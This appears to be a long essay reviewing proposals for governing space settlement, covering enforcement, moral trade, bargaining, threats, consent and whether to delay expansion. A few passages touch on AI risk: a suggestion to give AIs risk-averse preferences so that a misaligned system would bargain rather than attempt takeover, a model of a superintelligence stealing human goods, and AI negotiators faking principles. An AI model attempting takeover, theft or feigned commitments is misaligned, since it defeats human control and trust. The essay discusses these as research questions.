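In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Such a proof is useful only if the specification captures what people want. People could specify "no probe leaves without a copy of this program" quite exactly, but nobody can yet define astronomical suffering mathematically. The guarantee Forethought wants therefore seems much more achievable for launches than for suffering.

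Forethought argues that the nightwatchman might lock in little more than safety requires. It compares the nightwatchman with two more drastic options, converting everything within reach into hedonium and letting a supremely wise AI make every important decision. The nightwatchman is clearly less restrictive than either, but that does not make it close to the minimum. A version without the property rule would fix less, because the distribution of territory could still change, but it could allow conquest. A version that watched only for weapons able to destroy other settlements would fix less still and need much less surveillance, but it would leave cruelty unpunished. Whether Forethought's claim is right depends on whether conquest and unpunished cruelty count as catastrophes.

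### Other ways to keep order

The least restrictive alternative is no enforcement. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher examines Émile Torres's argument that going without it would risk a catastrophic war. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres argues that no ruler could keep order between stars, because the distances are too great and settlers might evolve into different species that did not understand one another. Their weapons might also be too powerful for deterrence to be reliable. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space as long as possible.

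Danaher replies that distance also removes reasons to fight. Isolated settlements would not compete for the same resources, and people would have little cause to care about neighbours 200 light-years away. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, likewise calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Danaher's point answers the fear of wars over resources well, at least once settlers have stopped racing for territory. But distance does not help the victims of a cruel government or protect anyone from a neighbour who accidentally triggers vacuum decay. Torres has a central ruler in mind, whereas a nightwatchman in each settlement would largely avoid the problem of distance.

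Deterrence between neighbours would need no common enforcer, but it works only if the neighbours can hurt an offender. They could not credibly threaten a cruel settlement if star systems are easy to defend. If star systems are easy to destroy, a surprise attack at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone saw it coming. To deter such an attack, the victims would need hidden weapons that could survive it, and would have to know who had launched it. Nuclear powers have solved similar problems with submarines, so deterrence might prevent some wars. It could not stop someone who wanted to destroy everything, including themselves.

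A single wise ruler, with a copy in every star system, could do far more than a nightwatchman. It could act where a written code has loopholes, and could prevent ordinary murders as well as galactic disasters. But it would have to be right about nearly everything, and its mistakes would affect every part of life. It would also be harder to check. Inspectors can test whether an AI stops forbidden launches, but to test whether it is wise, they would already need to know what a wise ruler would do.

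Parrack's restrained guardians are closer to Forethought's proposal, and Forethought credits Parrack with an earlier version of the idea. The guardians would hold the physical power in a civilisation but have very few rights to use it, while everyone else would have wide freedom but no means of conquest. The guardians could be intelligent beings whose safety people could verify, a collection of narrow automatic mechanisms, or both. Parrack would gradually give them more power in return for better assurances to people, and would let later cultures amend the definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that the guardians enforced.

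With gradual growth, people could first try the guardians inside the solar system, where signals between planets take hours at most and mistakes are easier to correct. A trial could reveal crude flaws, but it could not show that the guardians were reliable enough for a galaxy. If a thousand habitats ran for their whole history without a failure, people could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about three in a thousand. To show by trial alone that the rate was below one in 100 billion, they would need about 300 billion habitats.

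## Why rival factions might agree and what could stop them

The factions would have to agree on rules before anyone could enforce them. In early modern Europe, rival religious factions settled mostly because they were exhausted. Factions negotiating over the stars might have a better reason to agree, because their values may differ in ways that let each get most of what it wants.

### Trade between moral views

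In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any exchange that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but eats meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

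Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they would rather send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

Factions could divide territory in a similar way. Suppose there are 10 units of resources near Earth and 90 far away. Faction A cares mostly about its home region, so it values all the near units together at 90 and all the far ones together at 10. Faction B values every unit at 1. If they split both kinds equally, each gets 5 near units and 45 far ones, a share each values at 50. If A takes everything near and B takes everything far, each gets a share it values at 90.

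Neither side could gain much from there by bargaining harder. A could demand up to 40 of the far units before B would prefer the equal split, but that would raise A's total by only about 4.4 and lower B's by 40. B could likewise demand up to 4.4 near units, which would lower A's total by 40.

Even a weak faction might do well. Suppose B starts with only 1 near unit and 9 far ones. It can offer A the near unit, which A values at 9, in exchange for 72 far units, which A values at 8. A comes out slightly ahead, and B's holdings rise from 10 units to 81. But if A were a tough negotiator, it would give up much less, since B gains from any trade that brings it more than one far unit.

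Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, applies this idea to the long-term future. They doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view, and think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is trade between a well-motivated minority and everyone else. For example, people with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a small group of utilitarians filled the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The factions would bargain before settlement, trading claims to places nobody had reached.

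Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some differences between groups to remain even at technological maturity. Some groups will want habitable planets or beautiful regions, some will be more patient than others, and some will accept more risk, such as the chance that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

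The gains from trade shrink when factions want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If A also valued every unit at 1, the equal split would give each side 50, and no trade could make both better off. Similar values can even make trade harder, since two people devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

So far, moral trade has happened mostly on a small scale. Legislators regularly trade votes, but Ord finds strikingly little of it elsewhere. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Thousands of people posted offers, though several sites closed for fear of prosecution before a federal court ruled the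 practice legal. In 2012 another site planned to pair opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but shut down before completing any trades.

### Abundance as a reason not to fight

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that growth could let factions agree while giving up little, even if they want the same things. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he describes "Paretotopia", a range of futures in which every party gains enormously. The name refers to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In Drexler's version, the poorest people have orbital spacecraft, while billionaires build starships and keep their relative position.

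His 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, assumes that people value resources logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. Suppose two factions each start with half of the total, which then grows by 50%. A faction that keeps its half ends with 1.5 times its original holdings, while one that grabs 90% ends with 2.7 times its original holdings. Grabbing 90% more than doubles the faction's gain in value and leaves its rival poorer than before.

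If the total grows a thousandfold, half is worth 1,000 times each faction's original holdings and 90% is worth 1,800 times. Taking 90% instead of half now adds less than 9% to the gain in value, and the faction left with 10% is still 200 times richer than at the start.

A grab also risks a war. If failure leaves the greedy faction with only what it had at first, then with 50% growth the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92%.

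Drexler recognises that the argument depends on when the factions decide. It works if they decide on the whole expansion at once, because a fight would put the thousandfold gain at risk. Once each faction securely holds its half, a further grab would still multiply its holdings by 1.8, and it might have little to lose by trying. Drexler also grants that some people value status or power over others, which growth cannot supply to everyone. He believes technology could keep poorer parties secure from richer ones, but leaves the case for this to later work.

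### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty can also lead rivals to share. Suppose two factions could fight over 100 units, with the winner taking everything. Each values its holdings at their square root, so each extra unit matters less than the last. At even odds, fighting gives each side a 50% chance of √100, or 10, which is worth 5 on average. A guaranteed half is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both sides should prefer to share.

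If one faction has a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth 9 to it on average, so it will demand at least 81 units, because √81 is 9. Fighting is worth 1 on average to the other faction, so it would accept anything above 1 unit. They can still agree, but on very unequal terms. When everyone knows who would win, the stronger side has no reason to share.

The result changes if a faction's utility is linear, meaning it values the hundredth unit as much as the first. The table gives the smallest share each side would accept rather than fight.

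| Odds of winning | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 |
| 90 to 10 | 81 and 1 | 90 and 10 |
| 100 to 0 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

Two factions that value resources linearly gain nothing from removing the uncertainty of war, since their minimum demands already add up to all 100 units of resources. They would still gain by avoiding the damage. If war destroyed a fifth of the resources, each faction would expect 40 units at even odds of winning, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them between 40 and 60.

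Linear factions are also much more sensitive to overconfidence. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, two square-root factions will demand 49 units each and can still make a deal. Two linear factions will demand 70 each and can't, unless they expect war to be very destructive.

A cautious faction is easier to satisfy, but it may also get less. Suppose a faction with square-root utility and one with linear utility have even odds of winning 100 units. The cautious faction will accept 25 units and the linear one will insist on 50, so any agreement gives the cautious faction at most half. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that developers give AI systems a preference for guaranteed gains over gambles, so that a system that turned out to have the wrong goals would be more likely to strike a deal with humans than to attempt a takeover.

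Wealth may make linear preferences more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people who already have every comfort will spend further resources on whatever they never get enough of, which might be more years of bliss, more copies of themselves or a bigger collection of galaxies. They doubt that most of this spending will go to charity. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. A negotiation that would succeed while people still have ordinary needs might therefore fail once they are rich.

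### From real uncertainty to the veil of ignorance

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions"), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that people agree more easily on general rules than on particular decisions. Someone who cannot predict whether they will usually be in the majority has a selfish reason to choose rules that are good for an average member. Card players can likewise agree on fair rules before the deal, when nobody knows which rule will suit their hand.

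In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls took the idea to its limit with the "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties behind the veil know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, but nothing about their own characteristics, their values or their place in history. They can't favour their own faction because they don't know which it is. Anyone can apply this test of fairness as a thought experiment, but Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires people to actually be uncertain, and real factions know a good deal about themselves.

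They accepted that their theory breaks down when one group is clearly dominant. Such a group would have no economic reason to give others an equal say. A company or state with a secure lead in AI would be in this position. Superintelligent advisers could also reduce the uncertainty by predicting which faction each proposed rule would favour, even when no faction was clearly ahead.

Uncertainty about one's own future values might last longer than other kinds. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. A faction that suspects it may change its mind has some reason to protect views it now rejects. That reason no longer applies once the faction has finished reflecting, or if it doesn't intend to reflect at all.

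The number of parties also matters. Buchanan and Tullock note that when a decision needs everyone's consent, each party can try to claim the whole benefit by refusing to sign, and the most stubborn do best. If an agreement would create 100 units of benefit for ten factions and each holds out for 15, their demands total 150 and there is no agreement. Letting a large majority proceed without the rest would weaken the holdouts' bargaining position, but a faction left outside might still be able to launch a probe or build a superweapon.

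### Threats

In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas in a threat, one side offers to refrain from doing something terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob will probably wish that Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

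Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future. Suppose factions spend 1% of all resources on producing whatever their victims most hate. If bad things count only as much as good things, the future keeps 98% of its value, losing one percentage point to the wasted resources and one to the harm. If bad things count ten times as much, it keeps 89%. If they count 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good produced with the other 99% of resources.

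Threats do damage even if nobody carries them out. A conscientious faction may refuse to make threats but still give in to them, and so lose most of its resources to less scrupulous rivals. Better enforcement could make this worse, because a machine that can ensure a promise is kept can also ensure a threat is carried out.

A founding agreement could refuse to enforce deals obtained by extortion, and a ban on astronomical suffering would forbid the worst threats outright. But it is hard to decide what counts as extortion. If Alice asks Bob to pay her to close a farm, she may be offering a fair trade, or she may have opened the farm to get his money. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she would have done if Bob had not cared.

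Ord describes the same problem as one of "counterfactual trust". Paul needs to know that Victoria would not have given the money anyway, and she needs to know that he was not about to give up meat. Ord also worries that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering to pay if the offers clearly do more harm than good. That is reassuring in a market people can leave, but a faction facing a credible threat of mass cruelty cannot decline to take part.

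Tobias Baumann has proposed giving AI systems a "surrogate goal", an extra aversion to something harmless. An extortionist would then threaten to produce the harmless thing, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. But for this to work, the extortionist would have to believe that the AI really cared about the harmless thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely and that little public work exists, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats makes them more likely. They are unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

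### Factions that refuse to compromise

Some factions will object to a bargain however good its terms are. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison thought the US Constitution's compromises with slavery made it a pact with evil, and he burned a copy in public in 1854. Many people now think he was right about those compromises. A refusal to bargain can therefore come from moral insight as well as fanaticism.

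Ord thinks most moral views leave room for trade. Someone who believes certain acts are always wrong can still make any deal that doesn't require them, and may be an especially good partner if they believe breaking a promise is always wrong. By contrast, many people who judge acts only by their results would break a promise whenever that did more good and nobody would find out.

Trade is much harder with a faction that cares about what happens on other people's territory. In the example of near and far resources, suppose A regards B's way of life as an abomination and subtracts 1 for every far unit that B controls. Under the equal split, A's total falls from 50 to 5. If B takes all the far units, it falls from 90 to 0, so A now prefers the equal split.

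In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a disagreement between people who want the future to remain recognisably human forever and people who hope humanity will give way to a "worthy successor" with very different values. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might be able to compromise. They could divide space between them if the first group mainly wants a human home to survive, but not if it objects to successors existing anywhere.

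A majority can also prevent trades by banning what a minority values most. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to rich countries' bans on psychedelic drugs, which may be among the best goods available if pleasure is what matters. A long list of shared prohibitions could rule out some group's idea of the best life, so a short list leaves more room for bargains.

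### Power and broken promises

What each party would accept in a negotiation depends on what it would get without a deal. In the square-root example, a faction that raises its chance of victory from 50% to 90% raises the smallest share it would accept from 25 units to 81. Dividing resources by bargaining power therefore gives factions an incentive to arm themselves before negotiating, even if their efforts cancel out. Fixing the shares while the balance of power is still uncertain would remove much of this incentive, but a faction that expects to pull ahead will want to wait.

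A weaker party also has to consider whether the stronger one will keep its word. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models humans who can produce either a large stock of zinc to trade with a far more powerful AI or only enough for themselves. If they build up the stock, the AI gains most by stealing it, so they do better to produce little. Because there is then little to steal, the AI prefers to trade with them in two stages, on credit. Factions bargaining over stars cannot protect themselves as these humans do, by creating nothing worth taking until they have a deal, because the stars already exist.

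Ord suggests ordinary safeguards for moral trades, such as regular checks and deposits that a cheater would lose. The checks work because either side can end the trade if the other cheats, but a faction that has given up a galaxy cannot easily get it back. The proposed AI enforcers could solve much of this problem if both sides trusted them.

AI systems might also do the negotiating. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that they make commitments to shared values and norms, which could cover situations that no contract provides for. How to stop a negotiator from falsely claiming to have principles is still an open problem. Moorhouse sees great promise in moral trade, but in the forum discussion he agreed with a sceptical reader that people should not expect binding international treaties on space to hold.

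### Those who are not at the table

Every trade described so far is between parties that can bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress came from oppressed groups who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can do none of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers could create digital minds that never complain, and people who do not yet exist cannot object.

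These groups might still benefit if one of the negotiating factions cares about them. If most factions are indifferent to digital minds and treating them well takes few resources, a concerned minority could pay the others to do so. But the digital minds' protection would then depend on how much the minority could pay, and an indifferent faction could threaten to mistreat them to get a larger payment. Putting the most important protections in the common floor would avoid both problems, though the concerned minority would first have to persuade the other factions to agree.

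Weak states can speak for themselves, but they may have nothing that stronger states need and so may end up with almost no vote, like most countries in *AI 2040*. They could do better by bargaining as a bloc, or by joining early, while a leading power still needs their chip factories, minerals or political support.

Some governments have appointed representatives for those who cannot speak for themselves. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. Hungary created a similar post in 2008 and ended its independence a few years later. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori tribes of the river. These examples show that a proxy is possible and that existing powers decide how much influence it has.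 A proxy for digital minds or people a million years from now would also have to guess what they want.

### Whether the founders' consent binds anyone else

People usually have a duty to keep an agreement because they made it. The founders' descendants will not have made this one, so they need a different reason to obey it.

In 1689 John Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country and enjoys its protection tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though the crew carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left. Someone born in a settlement around a distant star would be in much the same position.

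A real exit right would make Locke's argument more convincing. In *The State Is Us (Perhaps), But Beware of It!*, the economist Pierre Lemieux reads *The Calculus of Consent* as implying that any individual may secede from the social contract, though they would probably lose its protection. A founding agreement could let people secede from taxes or shared projects, but not from a ban on triggering vacuum decay, because anyone who seceded would still endanger everyone else.

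Other philosophers rely on hypothetical consent. Lemieux explains that Buchanan and Tullock's contract is only a way of asking which rules everyone could accept, so it does not matter that nobody signed it. The parties to Rawls's agreement are imaginary too. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement people would have made is not an agreement. Even if I would have sold you my house last year, you cannot demand it today. Hypothetical consent may show that a rule is fair, but then the rule's fairness, rather than the consent, gives people a reason to obey it.

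A different argument appeals to fair play. H. L. A. Hart and Rawls held that people who benefit from others' cooperation should do their part. On this view, descendants who live in peace because their neighbours keep the rules would owe them the same restraint. Nozick replied with the example of a neighbourhood where residents take turns spending a day running a public entertainment system. He argued that someone who has enjoyed listening from the window does not have to give up a day when their turn comes, because they never asked for the broadcasts. His reply is weaker against a ban on weapons that could kill everyone, since nearly everybody wants that protection and nobody could get it alone.

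Rawls later relied on a natural duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they consented. A. John Simmons objected that this duty does not explain why someone should support one particular institution rather than another equally just one. The objection has less practical weight for settlers who live under a single set of common rules, but they would still be free to replace those rules with better ones.

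If the duty depends on justice, some parts of the agreement would bind later generations much more strongly than others. People already have a duty not to torture anyone or destroy a galaxy, whatever their ancestors signed. Their duty to honor the division of resources is weaker. Suppose one faction received most of the stars because it had the most weapons in the year of the treaty. The heirs of the other factions could reasonably ask why that should still matter. The favored faction's heirs could reply, using Madison's argument about war debts, that the bargain benefited everyone's descendants by preventing a war. That would justify asking later generations to bear a fair share of the burden of peace, but the burden could be far more than a fair share if the losing side had signed under threat.

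## Whether terms could be settled before large-scale expansion

While everyone lives around one star, factions can decide what rules every later settler will take with them. If probes leave without common rules, people at home can only send messages after them and hope the settlers obey. Writers on the subject therefore treat the start of large-scale expansion as a deadline. They disagree about how near it is and whether to try to postpone it.

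### How little it might take to launch

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. A fixed launcher in the solar system would supply their initial speed. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a replicator, a machine that could copy itself from asteroid material. They assumed a replicator of 30 grams, partly by analogy with the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large structure that makes more acorns.

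Of their four designs, the one that needs the most energy uses a fusion rocket. The whole probe weighs 15 tonnes and leaves at 80% of the speed of light, which takes about 9 × 10^20 joules. Sending two probes to each of 760 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10^30 joules. If collectors around the Sun turned a third of its output into usable power and the launcher wasted half of that, collecting enough energy would take six hours. The other designs need between 24 minutes and about two and a half hours. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a figure in the same range, minutes or hours.

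These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also considered a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, and found that the same project would need between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's energy output.

Large-scale expansion would first require solar collectors. In the paper's example, machines take Mercury apart to build them, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of material takes five years to become new collectors, which then power more digging. The planet is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary AI and replicators within the next few millennia, so the deadline for settling terms is close only if AI greatly speeds up their invention, which MacAskill thinks is possible.

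A faction that wanted only a head start would not need Mercury. Launching one of the paper's five-kilogram antimatter probes at 99% of the speed of light would take about 1% of the energy people now use in a year, not counting the energy needed to make the antimatter. Energy alone would therefore not restrict launches to a superpower, and building the probe would be the harder task.

Nobody could call such a probe back, because it carries only enough fuel to stop once. A message sent a year after launch would also take about 99 years to reach it. But MacAskill suggests that probes might build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. If every probe did so and followed the instructions, founders could settle some details after launch, at least for places a signal can still reach. They would still have to agree before launch on whose instructions the probes should follow.

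### Whether the contest would end sooner

An online debate in 2026 raised the possibility that the deadline comes earlier. One writer divided the competition into three stages, for control of Earth, the Sun's energy and the galaxy. The writer guessed that the first would determine about 70% of the long-run future, the second about 30% and the third almost nothing.

A group controlling the Sun's energy could stop its rivals from reaching other stars. Suppose a company uses lasers to push a probe towards Alpha Centauri and plans to use them again to slow it on arrival. A rival with enough power in the inner solar system could block the beam, and the probe would fly past its target. If this is right and factions wait to negotiate until someone is ready to launch, only one of them may still have any bargaining power.

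The writer also thinks a small lead could be decisive, because each collector helps build more. In their example, someone who noticed a rival's $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

The value of a lead depends on how quickly industry in space can double. A one-year lead makes the leader about 15% larger than the follower if industry doubles every five years, and about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every month. One commenter considered monthly doubling possible after AGI. At that rate, a million-tonne colony could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years.

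The same commenter doubted that anyone would get a year's lead. With technology like that, waiting a year would be like a country choosing not to grow for a century, so the commenter expected every faction able to start to do so at nearly the same time. Another commenter thought growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone went to space. A third doubted that anyone could do the work secretly, since it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme. The original writer thought a secret start had only about a 20% chance of working, and that even then it wouldn't work for long.

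In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) question whether an early winner would keep its advantage. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, but neither dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, inventors find substitutes, and democracies break up monopolies. They would even accept a rule that whoever seizes a resource keeps it, if property rights are clear and the holdings are medium-sized.

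This is a good reply to fears about companies that remain under a stronger government, as Standard Oil did when the US government broke it up. But a faction that controlled most of the Sun's energy would have no government above it. It might also care more about what happens in its territory than about any price a buyer could offer. The argument is therefore a reason to prevent any one party from becoming that dominant before the larger negotiation begins.

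### The case for waiting

Ord and MacAskill would rather postpone the deadline until after the long reflection, a period in which a safe civilisation would work out what is worth doing with the universe. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

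The main argument for waiting is that people have often been confidently wrong about morality. *The Precipice* leaves open what the reflection would conclude. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a blog post in favour of the idea, gives examples of what might happen without it. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery to other stars. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

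Adopting the wrong moral theory could do as much harm as a cruel custom. Suppose settlers can create a trillion people, each with a small positive welfare of 1. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, this is a gain of a trillion. Under a critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 2, each life counts as −1, so creating these people makes the world a trillion units worse. Philosophers defend both theories, and a civilisation that filled galaxies before choosing between them could not easily undo the result.

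At the rate Ord gives for the expansion of the universe, delaying by 10,000 years would lose only about two-millionths of the reachable volume. A reader replying to the blog post raises a larger risk, which is that the civilisation could be destroyed while it waits. If a civilisation confined to one solar system had a 0.01% chance of being destroyed each century, its chance of destruction over 10,000 years would be about 1%. That expected loss is about 5,000 times as large as the loss of territory.

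AI could make the wait much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of thought with AI assistance might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. The same reader objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience. If each step has a 2% chance of error, a 50-step argument has only a 36% chance of being sound throughout, however fast someone completes it. The reader would let moral reflection and expansion go on together. People could then learn from experience, but some lessons would come too late to help the settlements where people learned them.

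### The case against waiting

Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also grow used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and a pause meant to avoid lock-in might itself become permanent.

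In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter proposed a narrower version of the idea that would allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. A sceptic replied that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible in that sense, and that what matters is how hard a change is to reverse.

Another commenter thought people would never fund research on Alzheimer's disease while banning any treatment that let them live past 120. But the commenter allowed that people might delay technologies that are very expensive and bring them no obvious personal benefit. Sending probes to distant galaxies fits that description much better than medicine does. A ban on interstellar launches only is therefore the most realistic version of the long reflection. Politics and technology would keep changing during the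 ban, so it would not produce the calm that some supporters of the long reflection imagine.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the difficulty with a less dramatic case. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted 200 years to prepare for such a change would have to prevent that growth in the meantime. If growth can continue, they do not see what the long reflection adds, since liberal societies have been debating their values for centuries. They would probably see the delay that a launch ban adds before settlement as a drawback, because they would rather distribute property rights in space and let markets determine who uses what.

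In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that civilisation could not become safe enough to reflect without first making the decisions it meant to reflect on. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of decision the reflection is for. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for people in the distant future.

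A pause for reflection before large-scale expansion would be more likely to hold if it were short, because some group would eventually be tempted to break it and claim the stars for itself. Suppose 20 groups are able to launch, and each has a 0.01% chance of doing so in any year. The pause would have a 98% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand. Stocker therefore goes too far in claiming that if everyone knew about this temptation, they would also know that the reflection had no chance of being completed. Restraint might be enough for a short pause, but a long one would need enforcement, which Stocker expects to be authoritarian.

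Stocker also questions the purpose of waiting. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker suggests that some good ways of life may be incompatible, in which case no amount of thought would find the best one. This is a serious objection to reflection that aims at one plan for the universe. A founding agreement doesn't need one plan, because factions that still disagreed after long reflection could divide the territory. Reflection would still help them find out which disagreements rested on mistakes.

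Stocker and Hanson both fear that the wait would never end, and this concern is harder to answer. If the launch ban continued until people voted to end it, a minority might preserve it forever. If it lapsed on a fixed date, people might have to act before they were ready. One compromise would be to make the ban harder to renew each time. Extending it might take a third of the votes after the first century, half after the second and two-thirds after the third.

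### Ethics first or treaty first

Even people who want AI to do much of the reflecting disagree about when to negotiate. In the space plan that accompanies *AI 2040*, superintelligent AI may help to define torture and slavery. One reader of the plan asked why the delegates would stop there, since AIs that could solve those problems could probably solve the rest of moral philosophy soon afterwards, and the delegates could negotiate once they had the answers. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a forum post, likewise proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers first study ethics for a long time.

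The scenario author who called the treaty's details a sketch largely agreed, but warned that AIs might not become good at philosophy by default. Developers can check a proof or run a program, but have no agreed way to grade an answer in ethics. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives people years to work on this problem with AIs of roughly human ability.

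Putting ethics first also creates a political problem. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if an AI reached conclusions that most people rejected. Society could force everyone to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, which might persuade few people. Rival factions would have even less reason to accept the verdict of an AI that one of them had trained. They would have to agree on how to build and test the AI before they could use it to settle anything else.

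Delay could make the negotiation harder, since factions bargain more easily while they are unsure who will win or what they will come to value. But a treaty written early would contain today's mistakes. If negotiators decided which beings to protect before anyone knew which computations can feel pain, they might leave out most of the beings that suffer. Factions could get much of the benefit of both early agreement and delay if they first agreed to wait and to build AI advisers they could all inspect, then consulted those advisers before writing permanent terms.

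### A thin pact or a full settlement

A thin interim pact would contain only what cannot wait. Its signatories might agree to accept inspections, to set a date for negotiating the rest, and to send no self-replicating probe out of the solar system without general consent. A full settlement would also divide territory, define the common prohibitions and specify who enforces them. If the contest for the Sun matters as much as the 2026 debate suggests, even a thin pact would need to limit how much solar power any one party could control.

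*How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a new space law or treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, because few governments expect to need the freedom it takes away. The paper also suggests rules that would take effect only when an intelligence explosion began, or when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Parties give up little when they make a conditional promise, but the leading party will have the most to gain later by denying that the condition has been met. The signatories would therefore need to agree in advance on who measures the space economy and how.

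The essay's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill believes the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join a project the United States dominated. The United States started with a majority of the votes but accepted a smaller share in the permanent agreements, since losing control of a satellite company did not threaten its position in the world.

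Forethought would also delay the first probes while people reflected on the nightwatchman's code, preferably until technology was nearly mature and they knew what dangers the nightwatchman had to prevent. The delay would require some kind of thin pact, because no faction would hold back for long while another launched probes.

But the balance of power changes over time. Suppose two factions are equal when they sign, then one grows by 5% a year and the other by 3%. After a century the first is nearly seven times as large as the second, and it will demand a much better deal than it would have accepted at the start. The interim pact could guarantee each party a minimum share of whatever they later divide. That would protect the slower faction but also settle part of the hardest question before anyone had reflected on it.

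Mistakes in a thin pact are easier to correct, since people expect to replace it. But if it collapses before they do, they have no rules. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's writers gave its AI agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A space pact that failed at the same rate would have about a 4% chance of lasting 50 years intact. It might do better, because breaking a launch ban would bring a country no benefit at home for a long time, whereas a country that secretly built better AI would benefit at once. Still, the signatories would be wise to start working on the permanent terms immediately.

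Some people might prefer to stop at the thin pact. Goldstein and Salib imagine a spacefaring civilisation with many levels of federation, in which common rules become weaker as they cover more territory. The widest level would have only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations. This would give later societies the most freedom, but some victims of local governments would have no protection.

### Three early agreements

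People have sometimes made rules for territory before they knew much about it. Three cases give some idea of how an early agreement on space might fare.

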